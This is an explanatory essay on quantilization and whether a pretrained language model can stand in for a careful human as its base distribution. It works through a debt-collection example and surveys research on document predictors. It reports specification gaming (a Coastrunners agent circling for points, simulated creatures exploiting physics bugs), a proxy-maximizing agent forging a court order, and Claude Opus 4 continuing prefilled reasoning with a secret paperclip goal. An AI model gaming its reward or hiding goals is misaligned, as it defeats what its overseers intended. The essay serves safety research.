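# Can a language model that predicts documents stand in for a careful human as the safe base for quantilization?

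## What does quantilization need from its base distribution?

Quantilization is a method for limiting how hard an artificial agent pursues a goal that its designers could describe only imperfectly. An ordinary optimizing agent, or maximizer, takes the best action available to it. A quantilizer picks at random among the better actions, drawing from a base distribution, or base. This is a probability distribution over actions that the designers have some reason to trust, such as those a careful person would take in the same position. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the method in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. MIRI announced the paper in 2015 (*New paper*), and it appeared in the proceedings of the 2016 AAAI workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*.

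Quantilization has a short, sound safety proof, but nearly all the safety in the proof's conclusion comes from the base distribution. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on what the base is and where it came from.

### Why a strong optimizer needs restraining

Suppose a firm gives an AI system a clerk's task of recovering payment on a customer's overdue invoice. The firm scores each possible action by the chance that the money arrives within a month. This is a proxy score, an imperfect measure of what the firm wants. A forged court order might bring the money in faster than any honest letter, and the score does not penalize fraud. The harm that an action does and the proxy score does not count is the action's hidden cost.

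A limited search will seldom find the forged court order, but a thorough one will. It checks every possible action and keeps whichever scores highest, and some actions score highest because the proxy is wrong about them. MIRI's example is an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects real cases. An agent playing the boat-racing game Coastrunners raised its score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. Others got free energy from errors in the simulated physics.

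### The quantilizer and its bound

For a number q between 0 and 1, a q-quantilizer ranks actions by proxy score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a share q of the base's probability. It then samples one of these actions in proportion to its probability under the base. With q = 1 it keeps every action and so imitates the base. As q approaches 0 it behaves more like a maximizer, but it can still choose only actions to which the base gives some probability.

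The "top tenth" is a tenth of the base's probability, though people often misread it as a tenth of all conceivable actions. There may be thousands of ways to word a threat, but together they have little probability if the base is a careful clerk who would almost never make one.

Suppose a careful clerk has five options, with the invented numbers below, and only the forged court order does hidden harm, which costs 1.

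| | Base | Proxy score | 0.1-quantilizer | 0.01-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite reminder | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone call | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer of instalments | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Formal notice of legal action | 0.0199 | 0.70 | 0.199 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Forged court order | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| *Average proxy score* | 0.38 | | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
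| *Expected hidden cost* | 0.0001 | | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |

The careful clerk forges a court order once in 10,000 times. The 0.1-quantilizer does it once in 1,000 and the 0.01-quantilizer once in 100.

This pattern is general, and the proof takes two steps. Write B(a) for the probability that the base gives to action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer gives to it. For an action well inside the top share, Q(a) = B(a)/q, because dividing by q is what makes the surviving probabilities add up to one. An action that straddles the cut-off keeps only part of its probability, so it gets less than B(a)/q, and an action below the cut-off gets nothing. In every case, then,

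Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q.

No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was under the base. Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, and assume that it is never negative. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is the sum of Q(a)·c(a) over all actions. Putting the larger quantity B(a)/q in place of Q(a) can only raise that sum, which gives

expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected hidden cost of the base)/q.

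For the clerk, the bound is 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001 at q = 0.1 and 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01 at q = 0.01. The figures in the table equal these bounds because the one harmful action has the highest score, which is the worst case. If harm were unrelated to score, the quantilizer would on average do no more harm than the clerk.

The result is attractive because the designers don't need to know c, list the harmful actions or even be able to recognise one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, compares the base to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely fine, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible may end up with the rotten one.

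### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Suppose the designers will accept an expected hidden cost of at most ten times the base's, whatever the hidden costs turn out to be. A rule that makes any action more than ten times as likely as the base does will exceed that limit if all the harm falls on that action. Every acceptable rule must therefore keep each action's probability within ten times its base probability. Among these rules, the 0.1-quantilizer has the highest average score. It raises the highest-scoring action to ten times its base probability, then the second highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to one. Carey, restating Taylor's theorem, proves the matching result for a worst case over hidden costs, and adds that a strategy has no guarantee if it ever takes an action to which the base gives probability zero.

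Many methods that look similar to quantilization combine imitation with optimization by adding the two objectives with some weight, then taking the single best action. Where actions vary continuously, any single action has probability zero under the base, so, as Carey points out, the worst-case performance of an agent that always picks one has no lower bound. The quantilizer avoids this by randomizing.

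The theorem covers the case where designers know nothing about the hidden cost. If they know something about it, for example that forged documents are bad, they can do better by including that in the score. The theorem also does not determine q. *Embedded Agency* compares the risk level to a knob. Turning it seems to improve performance but also raises the danger, until the system fails, possibly all at once. In the clerk's case, lowering q from 1 to 0.1 raises the average score from 0.38 to 0.62. Another tenfold increase in risk adds only 0.08.

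### What the proof takes for granted

A bound of ten times the base's cost is useful only if that cost is small. If the clerk forged court orders 1 time in 20, the bound would be 0.5 at q = 0.1. At q = 0.01 it would be 5, which rules out nothing, because a certain forgery has a cost of 1. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions are supposed to come from and how anyone would estimate their expected error, and the theorem doesn't address either question.

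The bound also covers only one decision. According to MIRI's summary of the paper, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the clerk example shows why. Suppose that ten legal threats in ten days would break a debtor, though no single letter would. If the careful clerk chooses afresh each day, with a 2 percent chance of a legal threat, genuine or forged, the probability of ten in a row is about 1 in 10^17. A 0.01-quantilizer that also chooses afresh each day sends a threat every time. The designers can restore the factor 1/q by quantilizing once over whole ten-day plans, but then the single factor has to cover all ten days, and the gain in score on each day shrinks.

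The second step of the proof also assumed that c has only one sign, so that hidden effects are always losses. Real actions can have hidden benefits too. A polite reminder may keep a customer who goes on to place large orders for years, which the chance of payment within a month doesn't measure. MIRI's announcement mentions the resulting problem, that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Large hidden harms and benefits may cancel out in the average over the base, but a quantilizer changes the mixture of actions, so it can keep the harms and lose the benefits.

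### When hidden effects run both ways

Carey works this out in a framework he calls the robust reward problem. An action's true performance is the sum of an explicit reward, the proxy score, and an implicit reward, which nobody wrote down and which may be positive or negative. The base consists of human demonstrations, which are "k-adequate" if the implicit reward averages at least −k over them. This condition reflects the idea that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then show it in the demonstrations. Carey ranks each strategy by its worst performance across every implicit reward that fits the condition, and the ranking changes with the limits placed on the implicit reward.

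If hidden effects are never beneficial, Taylor's result holds, so the quantilizer's performance is at least its average proxy score minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. Carey extends this to cases where hidden benefits exist but cannot exceed a fixed size c, which lowers the guarantee by a further c(1 − q)/q. With the clerk's k of 0.0001 and q = 0.1, the possible hidden loss is 0.001 if hidden benefits are impossible, but 0.091 if they can reach 0.01, a hundredth of the harm of a forged court order. The loss grows because the small average harm that made the base look safe may now include much larger harms offset by benefits.

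If harms are bounded but benefits are not, quantilization has a worse guarantee than one of its two extremes. Designers do best either to take the top-scoring action and accept the worst possible harm, or to imitate the demonstrations and accept k. The proof shows that for any strategy there is an implicit reward under which it does no better than a weighted average of those two guarantees, which is never above the better of them.

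If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the base keeps a guarantee. Carey argues that any strategy that differs from the base must take some action more often than the base does and some other action less often. If the first action carries a hidden harm and the second a hidden benefit, in proportions that cancel under the base, then the base looks adequate but the strategy loses. Multiplying both effects by a thousand makes it lose a thousand times as much. In the clerk's case, suppose each polite reminder carries a hidden benefit of 13 and each offer of instalments a hidden harm of 60. The clerk sends reminders 60 percent of the time and offers instalments 13 percent of the time, so the two effects cancel. The 0.1-quantilizer never sends a reminder and offers instalments 80 percent of the time, for an average of −48.

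How much this matters depends on the task. For one letter about one invoice, "no hidden benefits worth counting" is a fair approximation, and the clerk's bound of 0.001 is believable. The approximation is poor for a system that runs a company for a year, because a company's ordinary decisions have large good and bad effects that no score accounts for. Taylor's title proposes the method for "limited optimization", and Carey's theorems support that restriction.

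### Why a careful human was the natural choice

Designers therefore want a base whose actions do little hidden harm on average, and they want some evidence of this. Human conduct in a familiar job fits well. For example, people have long chased unpaid bills, and the record gives some idea of how often they do serious harm in the process. In its announcement, MIRI suggests using "a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them" as the base, and describes the resulting agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

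The suggestion improves safety most when the worrying actions are ones people would find bizarre. MIRI gives the example of a system tasked with curing cancer, which could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. This strategy may score well, but the quantilizer will hardly ever choose it if the base gives it almost no probability. The same is true of seizing control of resources or building a maximizer to do the job. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents. This is compatible with MIRI's point, since the rarity of building a maximizer in the base makes the quantilizer unlikely to do it.

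The base distribution needs to be a careful human policy, meaning the distribution of actions that a cautious, competent person would take when really doing the task, rather than joking or describing what a villain would do. The person must be competent because the cap on how much a quantilizer can raise an action's probability applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If the base produces a working solution once in a million draws, a 0.1-quantilizer produces one at most once in 100,000. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a forum post on training agents that stay close to a human model, illustrates this with Sudoku. An AI may be able to solve the puzzle by its own methods but not the way a person does. Its imitations of a person filling in the grid will then usually be wrong, so quantilizing over them will seldom produce a correct grid.

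The careful clerk's distribution also needs some spread. If a clerk would certainly send a particular letter on a given morning, a perfect prediction of that clerk puts all its probability on that letter, and a quantilizer can only send the same one. The variety that quantilization selects from has to come from differences among clerks or in what occurs to them that day.

### Drawing samples and keeping the best

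LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a wiki entry last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. An exact quantilizer needs the cut-off score, which depends on the whole base distribution. An approximation only needs to draw N actions from the base, score them and keep the best.

This procedure, often called best-of-N, has the same kind of cap, with N in place of 1/q. It can choose an action only if at least one of the N draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most N·B(a). The expected hidden cost is therefore at most N times the base's. Ten draws from the careful clerk include a forged court order just under once in 1,000 times, about as often as the 0.1-quantilizer produces one.

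The two differ in the score they achieve at that level of risk. An exact 0.1-quantilizer always picks an action from the top tenth of the base. The best of ten draws comes from the top tenth only 65 percent of the time, because the probability that none of the ten does is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. For the clerk, best-of-10 has an average score of about 0.59, against 0.62 for the quantilizer. Drawing a larger batch, say 1,000 actions, and picking at random from the best 100 gives a closer approximation. The cap is still ten, and the approximation improves as the batch grows, but larger batches require more sampling and scoring.

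All of these rules limit the ratio between the agent's probabilities and the base's. Much practical work sets a weaker limit, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence a sample from one distribution gives, on average, that it did not come from another. For an agent with probabilities P and a base B, it is the average of the logarithm of P(a)/B(a) over actions a drawn from P. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms. Since a quantilizer's ratios never exceed 1/q, its KL divergence from the base is at most log(1/q), or 3.3 bits at q = 0.1.

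The reverse does not hold, because KL divergence is an average of logarithms and can stay small while one rare action becomes far more common. An agent that forges a court order one time in ten and otherwise behaves just like the careful clerk has a KL divergence from the clerk of about 0.86 bits, well under 3.3, yet its expected hidden cost is 0.1, a thousand times the clerk's. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* places both measures in one family of divergences, with KL at order 1 and the quantilizer's limit on the largest ratio at order infinity.

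### Where the samples come from

Quantilization needs a base distribution that a machine can sample from. The direct way to build one is imitation learning, which means recording what people did in many situations and training a model to take each action with the same probability they did. Carey did this with recorded human play in three simulated tasks. For most work no such records exist. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post on the same problem, starts from the premise that nobody knows how to write down a trusted base explicitly, and proposes training a generative model on what humans do.

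Pretrained language models are the most readily available generative models. Such a model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next fragment of a document, given everything before it. The user supplies the beginning of the document, called the prompt. If the prompt describes the overdue invoice and stops where the clerk's letter should start, the model will write a letter. It will write a different one on the next draw, so best-of-10 requires ten draws and a scoring rule. The clerk's bound of 0.001 carries over only if at most one in 10,000 of the model's letters does serious harm.

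## What does a pretrained language model predict when it is given a task?

The rate of one harmful letter in 10,000 describes what careful clerks do. A pretrained model assigns probabilities to something else, and people easily confuse the two because both can produce a letter to a customer. Quantilization needs the careful human policy:

P(letter | a careful, competent clerk is really handling this invoice).

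The model supplies

P(next text | a document like those in the training data has begun with this prompt).

A pretrained language model continues a text as its training documents would, whoever wrote them and for whatever purpose. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* tries to bring these predictions closer to what a careful human would do with a prompt that begins "You are a good person who wants to accomplish", names the task and leads into the person's own description. The post acknowledges that the prompt also fits someone who merely thinks of himself as good. Careful people also seldom begin a document by saying that they are good, so the prompt may suggest role-play or a writing exercise as much as a careful person's writing.

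Researchers call a model that has had only this pretraining a base model. The name is unrelated to the base distribution in quantilization, which a base model supplies only if designers choose to draw actions from it. Most commercial products run on post-trained models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Base models do not follow instructions reliably, because they continue an instruction as they would the opening of any document, and many documents that open with an instruction continue with more instructions. For this reason, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) put three worked questions and answers before each test question when it compared base models with instruction-tuned ones.

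### The training corpus as a camera

A model that has learned to predict what a security camera will show next needs some representation of the room, because the people and objects there largely determine the next frame. It also needs a representation of the camera, because a screen in front of the lens changes the picture while the room stays the same. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes thinking of language models in the same way. A language model's "camera" is the whole procedure that turned the world into training data. People wrote things, some of the writing reached the internet, and developers' software collected part of it, filtered it and cut it into fragments.

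To continue a text well, the model has to give weight to the hidden circumstances that could have produced it, such as who was writing, for whom, when and on what kind of site. It then continues as each of those circumstances would, in proportion to their weights. Writing h for one possible set of circumstances, and summing over all of them,

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(h | prompt) · P(continuation | prompt, h).

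By Bayes' rule, P(h | prompt) is proportional to P(h) · P(prompt | h). A circumstance h therefore gets a high weight if it is common among documents and often produces text like the prompt. The hypothesis is that a good enough predictor behaves roughly as if it did this calculation, even if the network doesn't do it explicitly. Hubinger and colleagues considered this plausible for the models of 2023, but they also offer other hypotheses, including that the model is a loose collection of heuristics.

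On this picture, a designer can tell the model only that certain words appeared, not that they were true. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional. When they gave GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it produced an essay saying that no single solution exists, as most articles with that title would. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title (ARC is an alignment research organisation), it produced a report that claimed to present the full solution. They could not tell whether this was the best solution the model could produce or just the kind of claim expected in such a report. Both runs used a post-trained model, so they are more useful as illustrations of this picture than as tests of it.

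The model also fills gaps in its information with whatever is most typical. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a text in which Evan Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might continue the text as though he moved to be near his family. A model with data on his childhood in the Bay Area might predict that an earthquake was the more likely reason.

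*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the same process in terms of personas, the characters a model learns to simulate from the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training data. In one example, the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the completion, David gives her a lukewarm reference. Nobody had asked the model to make David disloyal, but characters in stories with such a dilemma often are.

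### Three possible authors of one letter

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt about the overdue invoice leaves three possible sources for the letter.

| Source of the document | Weight given the prompt | Share of its letters that do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Careful clerk | 0.95 | 0.0001 |
| Careless clerk | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Story about a ruthless debt collector | 0.01 | 0.2 |

The careless clerk misstates the law or threatens the wrong customer, and the collector in the story does whatever the plot requires. Each letter the model writes will read roughly like the work of one of these authors. The model's average rate of harm is about 0.0025, 25 times the careful clerk's. But nineteen in twenty letters will read like the careful clerk's, so a designer who read a few dozen might well mistake the model for a careful clerk.

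The weights also change as the model writes, because each fragment it produces becomes part of the text it has to continue. Suppose a careful clerk opens with a legal threat 2 percent of the time, a careless one 10 percent and the ruthless collector 60 percent. If a sampled letter opens with a threat, the weight of the story rises from 1 percent to about 21 percent, and the careful clerk's falls to about 66 percent. The model then predicts the rest of the letter from the new weights. A careful clerk might have softened the threat with an offer of instalments, but the model now has a fair chance of continuing the story.

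### How documents differ from conduct

Fiction is the most obvious source of letters that no careful clerk would send. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would be a good title for an April Fools' post as well as a serious prompt. Unusual situations also seem to make fiction more likely. When they asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. They tentatively concluded that the model treats text about the future as fiction. A prompt about an AI system that recovers debts on its own authority could also make fiction more likely.

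A model can still repeat stock ideas from fiction after post-training. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with a goal of making paperclips, a standard example in stories of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal.

Hubinger and colleagues list fiction among the minor challenges and expect designers to overcome it by giving the model more observations, such as the document's date and web address. For the invoice, that could mean the firm's letterhead and the earlier correspondence. But by "minor" they mean unlikely to threaten human survival, and a 1 percent chance of fiction would still be serious for a firm that writes to thousands of customers.

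Careful, honest authors also write documents that contain terrible letters. A compliance course for debt collectors may ask which of four letters is lawful, where the other three are deliberately unlawful. A guide to fraud prints sample forged orders so that readers will recognise them.

Writing about an act is also much less risky than doing it. A clerk who sends a forged court order risks prison, while someone who writes one in a novel, a joke or an online argument usually risks nothing. Conscience, supervision and fear of the law keep the clerk's rate down to one in 10,000, but they have much less influence on what people write.

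Sincere accounts by real collectors are also biased. Someone who tells a forum how he made a debtor pay within a day may be exaggerating, and his colleagues who sent a polite reminder have nothing to post about. The corpus includes careless work too, and an accurate predictor reproduces its mistakes about as often as they occur. It also includes a few unusually able authors, whose presence matters more once designers keep only the high-scoring letters.

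A model can write a harmful letter even when it imitates a careful author, because the author knew things that never reached the page. A careful clerk who has won a case may write, "I enclose the court's order of 3 March." A model trained on such letters can write the same sentence to a customer whom nobody has taken to court, which makes it a false legal threat. The 0.0001 in the table's first row is therefore optimistic. Even if a prompt made it certain that the author was a careful clerk, the model would match the clerk's rate of harm only if the prompt also contained the facts the clerk relied on.

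Much of what clerks do leaves no public text. Phone calls go unrecorded and reminders stay in private files, while a scandal about bullying collectors reaches the newspapers. Published text may therefore be a poor record of how often things happen. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) benchmarks what models with 7 to 70 billion parameters have learned about real-world distributions. All the models performed poorly, and the instruction-tuned ones did as well as their base versions or better. The models are small by current standards, but their poor performance is consistent with this suspicion about published text.

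The author of the text that a model predicts may not be a person. Hubinger and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 finish an article on the future of AI with a line that credited "an AI writer", and they regard text by AI systems as much more dangerous to predict than text by people. Recent base models were probably trained on plenty of AI-written text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as relatively uncontaminated by such text, because nobody can rule out that the developers of later base models such as Llama and Mistral trained them on other models' output. If the prompt looks like an entry in a collection of prompts, the most likely continuation is more of the prompt.

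### How closely base models match people

Researchers have compared language models with people mainly in psychology experiments and opinion surveys, where base models usually come closer to people than post-trained ones do. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability models gave to almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in experiments. In three families of open models, the base version predicted the responses better than its post-trained counterpart in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap for instruction-tuned versions grew from 0.02 to 0.16, while the base models kept improving.

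This is less encouraging for quantilization than it sounds, because Binz and colleagues want models that reproduce human errors and variability. The gap was widest in language tasks and reasoning, and they suggest that base models capture human biases that training for correct answers then overwrites. A model that perfectly matched the whole population of clerks would include the careless ones at their true frequency, whereas the careful human policy deliberately excludes them.

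Binz and colleagues also tested whether describing a person in the prompt makes predictions more accurate. They put interview-style answers about a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and other details before the transcript. This changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations in both base and instruction-tuned models.

Descriptions have more effect at the level of groups. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three open base models and their post-trained counterparts answer 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew survey, either as unspecified members of the public or as, for example, Democrats, Republicans or Protestants. The base models' simulated groups differed in much the same pattern as the real groups, but the differences were about 70 percent as large. The post-trained models roughly doubled the differences. If a base model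 shrinks the difference between careful and ordinary clerks in the same way, a prompt describing a careful clerk will move the model's answers only part of the way from an ordinary clerk's to a careful one's. Nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

The base models fit the survey respondents' answers poorly overall. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the fit by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to coincide, and the base models averaged between 0.25 and 0.27. A uniform guess, which gives every answer the same probability, scored 0.27, and the base models beat it in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They beat it in 20 of 21 on a measure that gives credit for landing near the right answer on an ordered scale. The three-author mixture is at most 0.05 away from the careful clerk in total variation distance, several times closer than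 these models came to the survey respondents, yet it does 25 times the clerk's harm. Such distances average over everything that people do, while the hidden harm may come from one letter in thousands.

The base models' advantage isn't universal. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) followed one small open model through post-training and found that its match with human answers fell on two surveys but rose on the World Values Survey. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared 20 models and found that general-purpose ones predict a population's average response more accurately but underestimate how much people differ. Models trained on behavioural data kept more of that variety.

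Pretraining also leaves much about human behaviour unlearned. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports losses (lower is better) on an experiment in which people judged grammar. Base models from the Qwen and Llama families scored between 1.89 and 2.16, while models from the same families scored between 1.43 and 1.45 after further training on records of psychology experiments.

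Most of these studies concern short answers, and generated text tends to drift as it gets longer. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared log loss with entropy. Log loss is the average negative log probability a model assigns to text that people wrote, and entropy is the same average for text the model generates. The two would be equal if the model wrote exactly as people do. Cao and colleagues had base models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters continue the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a programming solution. As the text got longer, log loss on the human versions stayed level or fell slightly, but the entropy of the models' own text rose.

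Their simplified mathematical account attributes this drift to the many rare items in language. Sooner or later the model produces one that it saw only once in training, then has to continue from unfamiliar text and goes off course. At the rate of improvement they measured for newer models, cutting the error tenfold would take roughly 50 million times as much data for prose and roughly 700 times as much for programming. A short letter leaves little room for drift, but a plan for a year's collections could go badly astray.

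Developers usually suppress the drift by making the model favour its most likely fragments, or by post-training it. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the sampling temperature and instruction tuning both reduce entropy but increase log loss on human text, which means that the model covers less of what people write. This leaves a quantilizer with less variety to select from. Reducing entropy also gives no particular protection against forged court orders, because they consist of ordinary words.

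### The case for using a base model anyway

Some alignment researchers think a base model is already a usable safe distribution if it has had no reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards some outputs over others. One reason is that very few writers are forgers or villains, so a model that predicts ordinary writers will mostly behave like them. Another is that a pure predictor does not choose its predictions for their effects. Hubinger and colleagues assume that such a model chooses each output because it is the best available prediction, so it does not act to make the world easier to predict unless it is predicting someone who would. They judge that the distribution of articles written only by humans, including rare kinds of people, is "likely to be fairly safe".

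In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger recalls a presentation from early 2024 in which he gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that scaling up pretrained models would be a catastrophic problem by itself. He put the danger that reinforcement learning on top of them would inadvertently select misaligned personas at 10 to 15 percent.

These judgments are about catastrophe, but the clerk's bound depends on a much stricter standard. A distribution can be fairly safe in Hubinger's sense and still produce an unlawful threat once in 400 letters, as the three-author mixture does.

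In *RyanCarey's Shortform*, Ryan Carey (RyanCarey, 2021) observed that a prompted language model is itself a kind of quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. Prompting the model keeps only the documents that begin with the prompt and multiplies the probability of each by 1/q. If a prompt has twenty words and each had a one in ten chance of coming next, q is 1 in 10^20. The expected harm is then bounded only by 10^20 times the average harm of human documents, which rules out nothing. So even if human documents do very little harm on average, the text after a particular prompt could still be harmful, and designers need separate evidence about that prompt.

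Designers can get some of this evidence by sampling, and here a narrow task favours the base model. A model with the mixture's harm rate of 0.0025 has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one harmful letter in 1,200. To show with the same confidence that a model meets the careful clerk's rate of 0.0001, a designer would need about 30,000 letters with no harmful ones. A firm could read that many one-page letters, though it would be a lot of work. But the check finds only harms that readers can recognise, and quantilization was appealing because its proof holds even when nobody can recognise them. For example, a reader with no access to the court's records would accept "I enclose the court's order of 3 March" as the work of a careful clerk, even if no such order existed.

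## How much of the safety bound survives if the base is not the careful human?

The 1/q theorem holds whether the base is a document predictor or a careful human, because its proof uses only the cap on how much likelier a quantilizer can make any action than the base does. But with a document predictor as the base, the bound is the model's own expected harm divided by q, and no one has shown that this harm is low.

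In the mixture of three authors, each source adds its weight times its rate of harm to the total. The careful clerk adds 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000095, the careless clerk 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, and the story about the ruthless collector 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The total is about 0.0025, 25 times the careful clerk's 0.0001. Dividing by q gives a bound of 0.025 at q = 0.1 and 0.25 at q = 0.01, compared with 0.001 and 0.01 for the careful clerk. If a firm writes to 10,000 customers with a 0.1-quantilizer, the bound is an average of 10 seriously harmful letters with the careful clerk as the base, and 250 with the model.

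Four-fifths of the model's expected harm comes from the story, which has 1 percent of the weight. If that weight were 2 percent, with the extra point taken from the careful clerk, the total would rise to about 0.0045. Designers would need to know the weight of the rarest and worst author quite precisely, and that weight is the hardest to estimate.

Raising q cannot make up for the worse base, because even at q = 1 the expected harm is 0.0025, above the upper bound of 0.001 for the clerk's base at q = 0.1. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly expected that, in general, the statistical risk added by filtering would matter less than a training distribution that was unsafe to begin with. How close a quantilizer's expected harm comes to its bound depends on which authors write the high-scoring letters.

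### Carrying the clerk's record over to the model

Designers have some evidence about human clerks, which they could use if they could show that the model is close enough to a careful clerk. "Close enough" has at least two useful meanings. The bounds below are derived from the quantilizer's cap, not quoted from other work.

Write H(a) for the probability that the careful human policy gives to an action and M(a) for the model's. Suppose the model never makes an action more than R times as likely as the human does, so that M(a) ≤ R·H(a). The quantilizer then satisfies Q(a) ≤ M(a)/q ≤ R·H(a)/q. Multiplying by the hidden cost c(a) and summing over actions gives

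expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ R × (expected hidden cost of the human)/q.

The two factors multiply. With R = 25 and the clerk's cost of 0.0001, the bound at q = 0.1 is 0.025.

The condition only needs to hold for actions that have a hidden cost, so it doesn't matter how often the model writes polite reminders. But designers who can't recognise the harmful actions have to establish it for every action. No finite R satisfies the condition if the model gives any probability to a harmful letter that the clerk would never write. The three-author mixture probably needs an R far above 25, because that figure compares all harmful letters as a group, and almost no real clerk would send some of the threats from the story.

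The other measure is the total variation distance between the model and the careful human policy. Call it D. The probability that the model adds to actions beyond what the human gives them comes to D in total. In the worst case all of it lands on the costliest action, whose cost is c_max. Then

expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected hidden cost of the human + D × c_max)/q.

The mixture is at most 0.05 from the careful clerk and c_max is 1, so the bound is about 0.5 at q = 0.1 and 5 at q = 0.01. The second bound is useless because no cost can exceed 1. The mixture's true cost is much lower, since most of a careless clerk's letters are harmless, but the distance doesn't measure how harmful the letters are. The worst case can also happen. Suppose a model moves 1 percent of its letters from polite reminders to forged court orders and otherwise matches the clerk. D is only 0.01, but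 forged orders have the highest score, so a 0.01-quantilizer sends only forged orders. When the largest cost is 1, the bound is useful only if D is well below q.

### What training penalizes

Training does not supply the ratio bound, even if the training data consist entirely of careful clerks' letters. Pretraining lowers a model's log loss on human text. That loss equals the entropy of the text, which no model can avoid, plus the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's:

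KL(H‖M) = Σ H(a) · log(H(a)/M(a)).

The sum weights each action by how often humans take it, so the divergence rises sharply when a model misses something people do and barely rises when it adds something they never do. The careful clerk offers instalments 13 percent of the time, so a model that gave such offers no probability would have an infinite divergence. Suppose instead that a model matches the clerks except that it gives 1 percent of its probability to forged court orders, which no clerk in the data ever wrote. Its divergence is about 0.01 nats, and it would be the same if the 1 percent went to harmless spelling mistakes.

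A penalty on additions requires the divergence in the other direction, KL(M‖H), which averages over the model's samples. To calculate it, designers would have to know how likely a careful clerk was to write each letter the model produced, and a file of clerks' letters doesn't contain those probabilities.

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen et al., 2024) studies the same gap for reinforcement learning agents. Developers often limit such an agent's KL divergence from a model that imitates trusted humans. They hope that if the agent stays close to the imitation and the imitation is close to the humans, the agent will stay close to the humans. The paper's first proposition shows that this can fail however small the two divergences are.

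The proof uses a coin. The trusted human always produces tails, while the imitation produces heads with probability ε/2 for some small ε. The agent copies the imitation exactly, so its divergence from the imitation is zero. The human's divergence from the imitation is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. But the agent's divergence from the human is infinite, because the agent sometimes produces heads and the human never does.

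In the invoice example, let heads be a forged court order and ε be 0.01. The model forges an order once in 200 letters, but its divergence, as training measures it, is only about 0.005 nats. The agent in the proof does no optimizing, whereas a 0.005-quantilizer on the same model would send a forged order every time.

Cohen and colleagues argue that total variation distance would be a worse limit on an agent than KL divergence. They prove that if an agent must stay within a fixed total variation distance of its base, the only actions it makes more likely are those that maximize its score. This holds even if the base is a perfect copy of the trusted human. With a limit of 0.01, an agent based on the careful clerk himself could send a forged order about once in 100 letters. A finite KL divergence from the base at least rules out any action the base would never take.

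Accurate predictors of human text add things that no human wrote. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove a lower bound on how often a pretrained model that meets a calibration condition states false facts, even if its training data contain no errors. The bound applies to arbitrary facts, whose truth can't be worked out from the data. If no single fact is too probable, the rate is close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in training. The date and number of a court order are arbitrary facts, so a model trained only on truthful letters could invent them. Kalai and Vempala find no such statistical reason for errors about facts that tend to recur, so a polite reminder made of stock phrases is safer.

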